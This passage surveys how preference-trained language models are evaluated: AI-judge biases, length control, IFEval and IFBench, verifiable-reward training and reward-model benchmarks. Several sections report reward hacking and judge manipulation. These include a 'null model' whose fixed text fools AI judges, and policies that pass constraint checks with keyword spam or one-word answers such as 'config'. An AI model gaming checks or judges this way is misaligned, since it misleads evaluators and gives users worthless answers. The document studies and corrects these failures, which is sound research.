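Here $q$ is the difference in quality between the model and the baseline, and $g$ adjusts for the difficulty of the prompt. $\Delta$ is how much longer the model's response is than the baseline's, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model. The tanh function levels off, so once the difference in length is large, increasing it further has little effect. Setting $\Delta$ to zero and averaging over the prompts gives the corrected win rate.

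Suppose that $\phi = 1$, that every response is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and that all prompts are equally difficult. The length term is then $\tanh(1)$, or 0.76. A raw win rate of 20% corresponds to a total of −1.39 inside the brackets. Removing the length term leaves −2.15, which gives a corrected win rate of 10%.

The correction makes the score much harder to raise by prompting. When Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo for concise or detailed answers, its win rate against its own normal answers ranged from 23% to 64% before correction and from 42% to 52% after. WildBench's simpler rule turns a slight win into a tie if the winning response is longer by more than a set number of characters. Arena-Hard has an optional style control that adjusts for length, headings, bold text and lists.

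A length correction can also go too far. Hu and colleagues had people compare different kinds of GPT-4 responses with AlpacaEval's baseline.

| GPT-4's responses | People's win rate | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |

To explain such results, they treat a response's quality as the sum of two parts, desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxicity. Information mass is the amount of content, measured as entropy given the prompt, and tends to grow with length. When information mass was held roughly constant, asking GPT-4 for illogical or toxic responses cut its win rate well below 50%, and asking for logical ones raised it.

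On this account, people see the missing information in concise responses as a real shortcoming, and the length correction removes the penalty for it along with any bias. Hu and colleagues therefore match lengths before judging. GPT-4 wrote baseline answers in five length bands, and the judge compares each response with the baseline answer from its own band. The judge's win rates were then within about one point of human raters'. The human win rate for the concise responses rose to 30% in this comparison, so the corrected 35% was a fair estimate for responses of equal length but a poor estimate of how often people would choose the concise responses when lengths differ.

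### What a win rate means for a small model

A win rate measures how often the judge prefers a model's responses, but not by how much, and it depends on the baseline. Alpaca 7B, an early instruction-tuned model, won 2.6% of its comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, equivalent to about 21 of 805 prompts. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, one extra point of reward would raise this to 6.8%. The same improvement would raise a 50% win rate to 73%, a change that would be much easier to detect.

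Many experimenters therefore compare a small model with its own SFT version. A policy that has learned nothing then scores 50%, and a modest improvement moves the score noticeably. But the result has no fixed scale. If an SFT model wins 3% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo and a new policy beats the SFT model 70% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that the policy will win only 6.7% against GPT-4 Turbo. This conversion is approximate, because preferences between texts can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

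Low win rates are less of a problem for newer models. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to judge two 8-billion-parameter models. Before any new training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a raw win rate of 32% on AlpacaEval 2, and Qwen3-8B had 55%. On the more difficult second version of Arena-Hard, the Llama model had a win rate of only 5.6%.

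### Dialogue and summaries in the DPO paper

There was no standard SFT model for the dialogue task, so Rafailov and colleagues trained the base version of Pythia-2.8B on the chosen responses in Anthropic's dataset and used the result as the reference model. GPT-4 compared each policy's responses to single-turn test prompts with the responses labellers had chosen. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that beat the chosen responses, and it did at least as well as best-of-128 sampling.

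The dialogue experiment gives little evidence on whether DPO is better than PPO. Its PPO model was a public one that others had trained on the same dataset, but no prompt or sampling setting tried made that model beat the base version of Pythia-2.8B. The experiment therefore used best-of-128 as a rough substitute for PPO. The public model's poor results may be due to how its developers trained it rather than to PPO itself.

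In one dialogue example, GPT-4, acting as the judge, preferred a wrong answer to a correct one. A user asked for 7 plus 2. The DPO policy answered nine, then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". The labeller's chosen response was 11, which GPT-4 preferred, calling it direct and accurate.

The DPO and PPO summarization models started from the same GPT-J SFT model. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. Both figures are for temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next token. At high temperatures, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the base GPT-J model, while DPO's was much steadier. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's win rate was 36% and PPO's was 26%.

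To check GPT-4's judgments, 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students, compared summaries from three models with PPO's summaries at temperature 0. GPT-4 judged the same comparisons with two prompts. With the simple prompt, it had to choose the summary that better covered the most important points. With the concise prompt, the summary also had to leave out unimportant details.

| | DPO | SFT | PPO at temperature 1 |
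|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, people | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Agreement with people, concise prompt | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| Agreement with people, simple prompt | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| Agreement between people | 65% | Not measured | 87% |

DPO lost to PPO under the simple prompt and beat it under the concise one, so the winner depended on the wording of the judge's prompt. Rafailov and colleagues used the concise prompt for their main summary results because its win rates were closer to people's. This was reasonable, but it means human votes had already helped tune the judge for this task. A researcher who uses the same prompt for another task lacks that check against human votes.

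On the DPO comparison, the simple prompt's verdicts matched human judgments slightly more often than the concise prompt's, but they gave the wrong overall winner because their errors favoured PPO more often. Agreement rates alone would not have shown this. The concise prompt also put SFT's win rate 11 points below the human figure, which made preference training look more useful than it did in the human judgments.

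The volunteers agreed with each other only 65% of the time, which is also a low standard for a judge to match. If their errors were random and independent, a judge that always chose the majority's answer would agree with any one of them about 77% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with them 67% of the time, so it was about as reliable as a single volunteer. The volunteers preferred DPO in 58% of 272 votes, a figure with a standard error of at least three points.

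### How closely judges match people

The broader evidence for AI judges comes from comparisons between very different models. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on MT-Bench answers by six models ranging from the base LLaMA-13B to GPT-4. On the first turn, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with one another 81% of the time. These rates exclude ties and cases where GPT-4's verdict changed with the order of the answers. Including them lowers the rates to 66% and 63%.

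Agreement also rose with the gap between two models' win rates, from only about 70% for the closest pairs to nearly 100% for pairs that were far apart.

Benchmark developers usually report how well their ranking of models correlates with Chatbot Arena's. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings and is 1 when they are identical. Length control raised AlpacaEval 2's correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. Li and colleagues reported 0.92 for the length-controlled version on 20 leading models, slightly below Arena-Hard's 0.93. Lin and colleagues, using a different type of correlation, reported 0.89 for it on top-ranking models, compared with 0.91 for Arena-Hard and 0.98 for WildBench. Each of these papers reports the highest correlation for its own benchmark. Correlations also tend to be lower when the models are closer in ability, because fewer pairs are easy to rank.

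On Arena-Hard's prompts, the correlation with Chatbot Arena also depended on the judge. It was 0.95 with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.93 with GPT-4 Turbo, but 0.77 with Claude 3 Opus and 0.71 with Llama 3 70B. An open model is a cheap judge for a small experiment, but it may be a much worse one. Judges also tend to rate their own responses more generously. On AlpacaEval's prompts, Mistral Large won 28% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo when Claude 3 Opus judged, 33% when GPT-4 Turbo judged and 46% when it judged itself. All three judges still ranked the five models tested in the same order.

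### What the judges reward

An AI judge can score a model much higher after training that adds little to the model's knowledge. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 high-quality conversations, and its score on MT-Bench, which GPT-4 judged, rose from 2.74 to 5.95. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. Training on 77 times as much text raised the MMLU score to 47.1 but the MT-Bench score only to 6.00, because the small dataset had already taught the model the style that GPT-4 preferred.

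A prompt can have a similar effect without any training. When Hu and colleagues told models to give detailed, relevant and logical responses, GPT-3.5's raw win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 15% to 30%, and Llama 3 70B's rose from 34% to 57%. An experimenter could use such a prompt as a control. If the SFT model with the prompt does as well as the new policy without it, preference training may have taught the policy little more than to elaborate by default.

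In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) examined what drives Arena-Hard's verdicts, mostly using versions of Llama 3 8B with different kinds of preference training and SFT. They asked judges to rate style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness, and to give an overall preference. Averaged across four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness.

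These correlations don't prove that style determined the verdicts, because the judge gave all the ratings together and a model that writes well may also be more accurate. A second test gives stronger evidence because it changed one quality at a time in the best model's responses. It used GPT-4o mini as the judge.

| Change to every response | Fall in Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, plain wording | 8% |
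| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

An important factual error lowered scores far less than an irritating tone did. The test had no human raters for comparison, and people might also miss one wrong fact in a long answer. Even so, few developers would want a training method to reward tone so much more than accuracy.

Feuer and colleagues also found that judges' preferences did not correlate with benchmarks of knowledge, safety and instruction-following that have definite right answers. Some of this gap comes from human preferences, which also differ from the benchmarks. Among eight leading models, Arena-Hard's scores correlated at 0.51 and 0.40 with two collections of such benchmarks, while Chatbot Arena's human votes correlated at only 0.65 and 0.68 with them.

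### Winning without answering

A deliberate attack can make scores unrelated to quality. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes a "null model" that gives the same response to every prompt. The response answers none of the prompts and consists only of text designed to confuse the judge about what it is comparing. The null model reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2, 83.0% on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of ten on MT-Bench. The best verified scores by real models at the time were 57.5%, 82.6% and 8.96.

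The attack text was tuned on prompts from UltraFeedback, on the assumption that an attacker couldn't see the test prompts. Length control did not stop the attack, because the response was short and so its corrected win rate was higher than its raw one of 76.9%. Responses that simply praised themselves or asked for a high mark got win rates below 1% from GPT-4.

An ordinary DPO run is very unlikely to produce such a text, so the attack is no reason to think published gains are fake. The risk is greater when a judge's verdicts are the training reward, because this makes overoptimization more likely. Reading a sample of outputs would immediately expose a null model, but not a subtler bias towards polite, detailed answers.

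### Ranking chatbots and detecting a small gain

High correlations with Chatbot Arena are good evidence that a judge can rank finished chatbots from different developers. In most experiments with small models, the judge has to detect whether one version of a model is slightly better than another, which is harder.

A ranking can correlate very highly with the true ranking and still put many neighboring models in the wrong order. For example, if 38 models start in their true order and the first is swapped with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, all 19 swapped pairs are in the wrong order, but the Spearman correlation with the true ranking is 0.996.

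Li and colleagues measured how well benchmarks separate models by counting the pairs of models whose 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. Of the 190 pairs among 20 leading models, MT-Bench separated 43, despite a correlation of 0.90 with Chatbot Arena. Length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 separated 158, and Arena-Hard separated 166. Two checkpoints from one training run usually differ much less in quality than most of these pairs.

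Judges are also less consistent when responses are similar. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues sampled two answers to each MT-Bench question from GPT-3.5 and showed them to GPT-4 in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases, and in 30% it chose whichever answer came first. Randomising the order turns this bias into noise, which pulls the measured win rate towards 50%, so experiments need more prompts.

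Using more prompts doesn't remove a judge's bias towards one of the two versions, such as a preference for its length or style. In a comparison by Hu and colleagues, DPO lengthened the average response of the 7-billion-parameter Tülu 2 from 204 to 283 words. The model's win rate rose from 3.6% to 8.3% against AlpacaEval's usual baseline, but only from 5.8% to 9.0% against baseline answers of matching length. DPO therefore multiplied the model's odds of winning by 2.4 against the usual baseline and by 1.6 against the length-matched one, so the usual benchmark exaggerated a real gain.

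Newer judges still have some of these faults, although the 2023 error rates may not apply to them. On *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for judges, GPT-4o with Arena-Hard's judging prompt was right on only 57% of pairs. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) still lists preferences for certain positions and for a judge's own responses among the known biases. It also cites a 2025 finding by Gao and other researchers that judges that do well on single examples can rank whole systems wrongly. *FairJudge* (2026) presents a judge designed to be less biased and more consistent.

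Benchmarks can also disagree about the same trained models. Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a new method and with several existing ones. The new method led the existing method with the best average score by 26 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, 6 points on raw AlpacaEval 2 and 2 points on the original Arena-Hard. With Qwen3-8B, it came first of five methods on AlpacaEval 2 and last on the original Arena-Hard, where all five were within two points of one another. The Llama model trained with the new method had an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 70% with length control and 53% without it. When the length-controlled rate is higher, the model's responses are usually shorter than the baseline's. In Hu and colleagues' test, length control differed most from people's choices when responses were short.

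## Tests with instructions a program can check

Because an AI judge's verdict can change with a response's tone or its position in the prompt, some benchmarks test only instructions that a short program can check, rather than rating the response as a whole. A program that searches a response for commas, for example, returns the same result every time.

### IFEval

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced IFEval in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. It has 541 prompts and 25 types of verifiable instruction. A prompt might ask for at least 25 sentences, a response entirely in lowercase, or no commas. To write the prompts, they added one to three random instructions to a simple request, then used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording. They also checked and edited every prompt by hand.

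The strict check runs the program on the response as it stands. It sometimes rejects a response that a person would accept. For example, the opening line "Sure, here it is:" makes a response fail if it has to be all lowercase. The loose check runs the program on eight versions of the response, made by keeping or removing the first line, the last line and the asterisks for bold and italics. The response passes if any version does. This can let through responses that should fail. Under a 100-word limit, a 120-word response passes if its last line has 30 words.

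Accuracy can be averaged over instructions or over prompts. Suppose one prompt has a single instruction, which the model follows, and another has three, of which it follows two. The model followed three of the four instructions, so its instruction-level accuracy is 75%. It followed every instruction in only one of the two prompts, so its prompt-level accuracy is 50%. Prompt-level accuracy falls quickly as the number of instructions per prompt grows. A model that follows each instruction 90% of the time, independently, follows all the instructions in a three-instruction prompt about 73% of the time.

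Combining each of the two checks with each of the two averages gives four scores. GPT-4's scores ranged from 76.9% to 85.4% in 2023. Some papers report one of the four scores, and others report their mean. With 541 prompts, a prompt-level score near 80% has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points.

IFEval doesn't measure answer quality. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requires fewer than 487 words. A response under that limit passes even if it names the wrong person or is about something else. Training that improves answers in general may not raise the IFEval score. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), training on selected examples improved results on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but training on the full dataset gave the best IFEval results.

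### IFBench and unfamiliar constraints

By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. Developers often generated training data from IFEval's own 25 instruction types, so a high score could come from practice on those types. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, built IFBench to test models on instructions they had not practised. It has 58 new types of verifiable instruction. They collected some from people who use language models and wrote others to test skills such as counting and copying. For example, one type requires two statements for every question, and another requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet.

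The 300 test prompts combine these constraints with requests from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The researchers used only conversations left out of WildChat's public release, and people checked that each constraint suited its request. Scores were far lower than on IFEval.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 82.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7% | 31.3% |
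| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7% | 16.7% |

Larger models also did much worse on IFBench than on IFEval. *STAIF* (2026), which presents a training method for complex instructions, reports that GPT-4.1's strict prompt-level accuracy is 87.8% on IFEval and 38.7% on IFBench.

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints. But they deliberately chose difficult constraints for IFBench, so a model with no practice on either set would probably do worse on IFBench than on IFEval. The drop in scores from IFEval to IFBench therefore reflects both overfitting and greater difficulty.

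### How small models score now

Liquid AI, which makes models to run on phones and laptops, publishes scores for its LFM models alongside competitors' scores. The figures below come from its *Introducing LFM2.5* and *LFM2.5-350M*. According to the 1.2-billion-parameter model's card on Ollama, its IFEval comparison uses the mean of the four accuracies.

| Model | Parameters | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
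| LFM2-350M | 0.35 billion | 65.0% | 18.2% |
| LFM2.5-350M | 0.35 billion | 77.0% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.8 billion | 59.9% | 22.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | 52.4% | 15.9% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 billion | 63.3% | 20.5% |
| Granite 4.0 1B | 1 billion | 79.6% | 21.0% |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 1.2 billion | 86.2% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 73.7% | 21.3% |

Liquid AI's *Deploy local agents everywhere with LFM2.5-2.6B* (August 2026) reports IFBench scores of 59.2% for LFM2.5-2.6B and 56.5% for Qwen3.5-9B, a model more than three times its size.

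GPT-4's four IFEval scores in 2023 averaged 81.3%, and a 1.2-billion-parameter model now scores higher. This is probably due in part to training aimed at this kind of instruction. Granite 4.0 1B comes within two points of GPT-4's average on IFEval but satisfies only 21% of IFBench prompts.

The same model can also get different scores from different researchers. *STAIF* reports a strict prompt-level accuracy of 64.8% on IFEval for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports 72.6%. The program always scores a given text the same way, so the gap probably comes from how each team generated the responses. A gain of a few points is convincing only if the same team tested both models in the same way.

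### What preference training adds

The scores that model makers report don't isolate the effect of preference training. For LFM2.5, Liquid AI increased the pretraining text from 10 to 28 trillion tokens and also expanded reinforcement learning. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) shows that the earlier LFM2 models had already received preference training.

*SmolTulu* (Alrashed, 2024) reports scores before and after DPO from an early experiment that applied Tülu 3's training recipe to the base version of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The two trained versions used different learning rates and batch sizes.

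| IFEval average | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 61.0% | 67.7% |
| Second version | 47.8% | 56.6% |

DPO added 6.7 points to the first version and 8.8 to the second. Training settings mattered more, since the two versions were already 13.2 points apart after SFT. SmolLM2's official Instruct model scored 56.7%, so comparing it with the finished second version would have suggested that the new recipe brought no improvement.

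Alrashed found no IFEval prompts in the training data. However, a search for copied prompts wouldn't detect training examples that use the same 25 types of instruction. Pyatkin and colleagues list Tülu 3 among the projects that used synthetic data aimed at precise instruction following.

DPO raised the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3's score on IFEval from 72.8% to 81.1% and on IFBench, which tests unfamiliar constraints, from 20.7% to 25.5%. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which uses an AI judge, rose much more, from 12.4% to 33.5%.

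### Using the check as the reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with the checking program. Pyatkin and colleagues used it with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that compares several responses to the same prompt. Suppose the policy writes 16 responses to a prompt with one constraint, and four pass. If a pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, the average reward is 0.25. GRPO makes the four responses above that average more probable and the other 12 less probable. If all 16 fail, their rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

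The method works only if the starting model sometimes succeeds. Peng and colleagues checked this on IFEval with two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The share of prompts with at least one passing response was over 20% higher with 64 attempts per prompt than with one.

Pyatkin and colleagues trained on IFEval's 25 types of constraint and 29 new ones, none of which appear in IFBench. Several of their experiments varied the training data:

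- Prompts with up to five or six constraints gave better results than prompts with up to three, although IFEval prompts have at most three and IFBench prompts at most two. The reward adds up the constraints met, so a response that meets three of five still earns more than one that meets two.
- Adding more of IFEval's types to the 29 new ones raised IFEval scores but had less effect on IFBench.
- Training with different numbers from those in the test lowered IFEval scores. For example, the policy practised limits of 20 to 40 sentences and then faced limits of 1 to 20. A wide range that included the test values often worked better than the test range alone.

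The last two results support the overfitting explanation, because how much training helped depended on how closely it matched the test. But some of the skill transferred. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 3,798 prompts that used only the 29 new types. Its IFBench score rose from 23.7% to 33.3%, and its IFEval score from 81.5% to 84.5%.

The checking program can also label preference pairs for DPO. Pyatkin and colleagues took responses from five models and paired a response that met every constraint with one that did not. They then trained Tülu 3 8B with DPO or GRPO on the same prompts.

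| Training, strict accuracy | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, starting from the SFT model | 76.9% | 25.2% |
| GRPO, starting from the SFT model | 85.8% | 28.6% |
| DPO, starting from the DPO model | 79.7% | 29.3% |
| GRPO, starting from the DPO model | 89.7% | 30.6% |

GRPO's lead on IFEval is clear. The IFBench differences of 3.4 and 1.3 points are less certain, because a 30% score on 300 prompts has a standard error of 2.6 points. DPO was also at a disadvantage because its data contained few successes on difficult prompts. Among responses that met every constraint, 54% had only one constraint to meet and 2% had five.

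### The price in answer quality

The strongest training run started from the DPO version of Tülu 3 8B. It greatly improved constraint scores but lost much of the gain in AI judge scores from preference training.

| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After DPO | 81.1% | 25.5% | 33.5% |
| After RLVR | 92.2% | 44.6% | 21.3% |
| After RLVR with a reward model | 86.1% | 30% | 31.6% |

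In one training example, the task is to find the price that maximises a flower shop's profit. The constraints require at least 972 words, several unrelated keywords and six highlighted passages. The trained policy did not address the pricing problem and repeated the keywords in bold many times.

To discourage this, Pyatkin and colleagues added an ordinary reward model. A response that met some constraints received an extra point if the reward model scored it above 7, and lost half a point otherwise. This restored most of the AlpacaEval 2 score but removed about three-quarters of the gain on IFBench.

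A policy can score well on IFBench without being a useful assistant. When RLVR was applied directly to the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, with no prior SFT or preference training, the resulting model scored 53.7% on IFBench but had a 1.1% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

### VerIF: code and a model's judgment

VerIF, a method from Peng and colleagues, uses both a program and a language model to check responses, because code can count words but can't recognise a formal style. The program checks hard constraints, which concern length, format and keywords, while QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, judges soft ones, such as style and content. Each gives 1 if the response meets all the constraints it checks and 0 otherwise, and the reward is the average of the two scores. A response that meets every hard constraint but misses a soft one therefore earns 0.5.

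The SFT version of Tülu 3 8B was trained on about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each. About 78% of the constraints were soft. The table gives strict prompt-level accuracy on IFEval and the share of instructions fully satisfied on CFBench, which covers a broader range of constraints.

| Reward | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 68.4% | 63% |
| Code for hard constraints, model for soft | 84.5% | 72% |
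| Model for all constraints | 81.7% | 70% |
| Model for soft constraints only | 76.2% | 73% |
| Code for hard constraints only | 74.7% | 59% |

With the code check alone, the policy improved on IFEval and got worse on CFBench. When a model did all the checking, the policy came within three points of the full method on IFEval, so most of the benefit didn't depend on exact checks. However, the reward also rose fastest in that setting, and Peng and colleagues suspect that the policy was learning to exploit the checker.

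VerIF raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 7.9% to 22.0%, while Pyatkin and colleagues' training lowered it. The two started from different models, and VerIF's was an SFT model that had not yet had preference training, so it had more room to improve. When Peng and colleagues applied VerIF to a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model instead, the win rate fell from 16.6% to 15.5%.

The second checker, QwQ-32B, occupied eight data-centre GPUs and took about 180 seconds per batch, or roughly 80% of the training time. Peng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter replacement that runs on one GPU, and the resulting policy scored 80.0% on IFEval.

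### Diagnosing reward hacking

In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (October 2026) measured the trade-off between constraint satisfaction and response quality by scoring each response on the two separately. Constraint satisfaction is loose prompt-level accuracy on IFBench. For quality, an AI judge that doesn't see the constraint rates how well the response answers the request, from 1 to 10.

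Very large models can also pass a check with a poor answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 for quality on one request. When the same request also told it to include exactly five numbers, its whole response was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,", which passed the check but scored 2.00 for quality. Among the leading models tested, those that satisfied constraints more often tended to give lower-quality answers.

The training experiments covered Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without written reasoning, and the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 after DPO. The training data had 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints from IFEval and the 29 newer types. These are the averages across the five set-ups:

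| | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.0% | 4.51 |
| RLVR | 44.9% | 2.96 |
| CALIF, the proposed correction | 34.6% | 4.59 |

One prompt was to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times. The original policy gave a good explanation that passed the check. After RLVR, the policy responded with only the word "config", which also passed.

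Some loss of quality may be unavoidable. If a user asks for every third word in French, a judge who doesn't know this will mark down a correct response. But RLVR also lowered quality by 1.26 points on prompts where the policy had passed both before and after training. The constraint can't explain that decline, since the original policy had met it with a better answer. The judge may also have favoured longer responses, and Qwen3-1.7B's average response shrank from 485 to 152 tokens. The exact size of the loss is uncertain because AI judges gave the quality scores, but one-word explanations are clearly worse.

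### How the correction works

CALIF stands for Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following. It starts from Bayes' rule. For a request $x$, constraints $c$ and response $y$,

$$P(y \mid x, c) \;\propto\; P(y \mid x) \cdot P(c \mid x, y)$$

The symbol $\propto$ means that the two sides differ only by a factor that is the same for every response. $P(c \mid x, y)$ is the probability that the response meets the constraints, which the checking program supplies. RLVR's reward leaves out $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of the response given the request alone. This probability would be very low for "config", because a model asked to explain code would hardly ever give that answer.

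The frozen reference model can estimate this missing factor. Before training, CALIF has it write one response to the request with the constraints and one without them. It then computes the average log probability per token of each response, given only the request. These two values set a lower and an upper bound for the policy's responses during training.

| Response's average log probability | Reward |
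|---|---|
| Below the lower bound | Share of constraints met |
| Between the bounds | Share of constraints met, plus 0.1 if it met any |
| Above the upper bound | 0 |

The upper bound is needed because the most probable text is often repetitive. When Yoon and colleagues rewarded probability without a limit, the policy learned to write long, repetitive responses. Results for Qwen3-1.7B without written reasoning show the effect of each part.

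| Qwen3-1.7B | Constraint satisfaction | Quality | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
| RLVR | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.0% | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.7% | 3.51 | 780 |
| Unlimited probability bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 |

Raising the KL penalty coefficient from 0.001 to 0.05 restored RLVR's quality score to 3.98, but left constraint satisfaction at 23.0%, less than one percentage point above the original policy.

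CALIF uses little extra compute. It needs two reference responses per prompt, at most one more forward pass of the reference model over each training response, and no judge or reward model. Its main drawback is that its average gain in constraint satisfaction is only about 43% of RLVR's. Some of the lost passes on the constraint checks were near-empty answers, but others may have been good ones.

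Yoon and colleagues also used three benchmarks that grade responses against written criteria, including some that code can't check. CALIF beat the original policy in 40 of 45 comparisons (nine measures in each of five set-ups), and RLVR beat it in 14. RLVR beat CALIF only on format, the measure closest to its training reward. These results are better evidence of improved instruction-following than the IFBench scores alone, although the 45 comparisons overlap and so are not independent.

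### What a pass is worth

Program checks are most trustworthy when they weren't used in training. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) evaluates a 4-billion-parameter model with IFEval and cites the null model's success with AI judges. A null model, which gives every prompt the same response, could pass some IFEval prompts, such as those that forbid commas, but it couldn't include the different keywords that other prompts require. Ordinary DPO on preference pairs also does little to encourage near-empty answers. A clear IFEval gain after such training is therefore good evidence that the policy follows simple, explicit instructions more often, even though the reward model's benchmark score is only weakly correlated with IFEval.

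When the check is also the reward, a higher pass rate is weak evidence of better instruction-following, even on new constraints. The policy may have learned to satisfy constraints in general by giving worse answers, as it did on IFBench. Comparing answer quality on prompts that the policy passes both before and after training can reveal a decline that wasn't necessary to meet the constraints.

Answering these prompts well shows only that a model can follow a narrow range of instructions. *IFMTBench* (2026) tests whether models follow instructions about translation. Across 15 models, its rankings correlated at 0.92 with IFEval's and 0.87 with IFBench's, largely because bigger models did better on everything. Among the top eight models, the correlations fell to 0.65 and 0.55, and with so few models, either correlation could be due to chance. Gemma 4 31B led on IFEval with 93.2% but came fourth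 at following translation instructions.

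## Studies linking reward-model scores to the trained model's quality

Benchmarks for reward models usually measure accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen response higher. Measuring accuracy takes far less time than training a policy, so developers use it to decide which reward model to train against. This makes sense only if training against a more accurate reward model produces a better policy.

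### RewardBench 2 and best-of-16

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested the link between reward-model scores and the trained model's quality with a new benchmark of 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (staying on the question) and ties. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished requests from real users. In five of the domains, the reward model scores four responses, only one of which is right, so guessing earns 25%. In the ties domain, questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow" have several right answers, and the reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without large gaps between the right ones.

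RewardBench 2 examines whether a reward model's score on the benchmark predicts how well it selects responses on other benchmarks. The SFT version of Tülu 3 8B wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven other benchmarks, including GSM8K, IFEval and AlpacaEval 2, and each of 113 reward models picked the response it scored highest. Across the 113 reward models, the average score on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the average result on the seven benchmarks.

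The figure was so high partly because the reward models ranged widely in quality, which makes any ranking easier to predict. The SFT model was also weak enough that the choice among its responses mattered. When Malik and colleagues tried stronger models, so many of the 16 responses were correct that the test could not separate good reward models from bad ones.

The link was weaker for IFEval. IFEval results were also less correlated with results on the other benchmarks, so part of the reason is that meeting a word limit is a different skill from solving a mathematics problem. But reward models also seem to measure this skill poorly. In the precise instruction following domain, one response satisfies a constraint from IFBench and three don't. The best reward model scored 66.3% in this domain, compared with 98.4% on focus. Every leading model had its lowest score of the six domains in precise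 instruction following.

### Seventeen PPO runs

Malik and colleagues also trained the SFT model with PPO against 17 of the reward models and averaged the results over nine benchmarks. The SFT model scored 54.1 before PPO. The DPO version of Tülu 3 8B, trained on the same kind of preference data, scores 60.3.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the Tülu 3 family, with training prompts that match PPO's | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
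| Three from the Tülu 3 family, trained on flipped labels | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Three from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Two from the Tülu 3 family, with different training prompts | 65.8 to 67.1 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |

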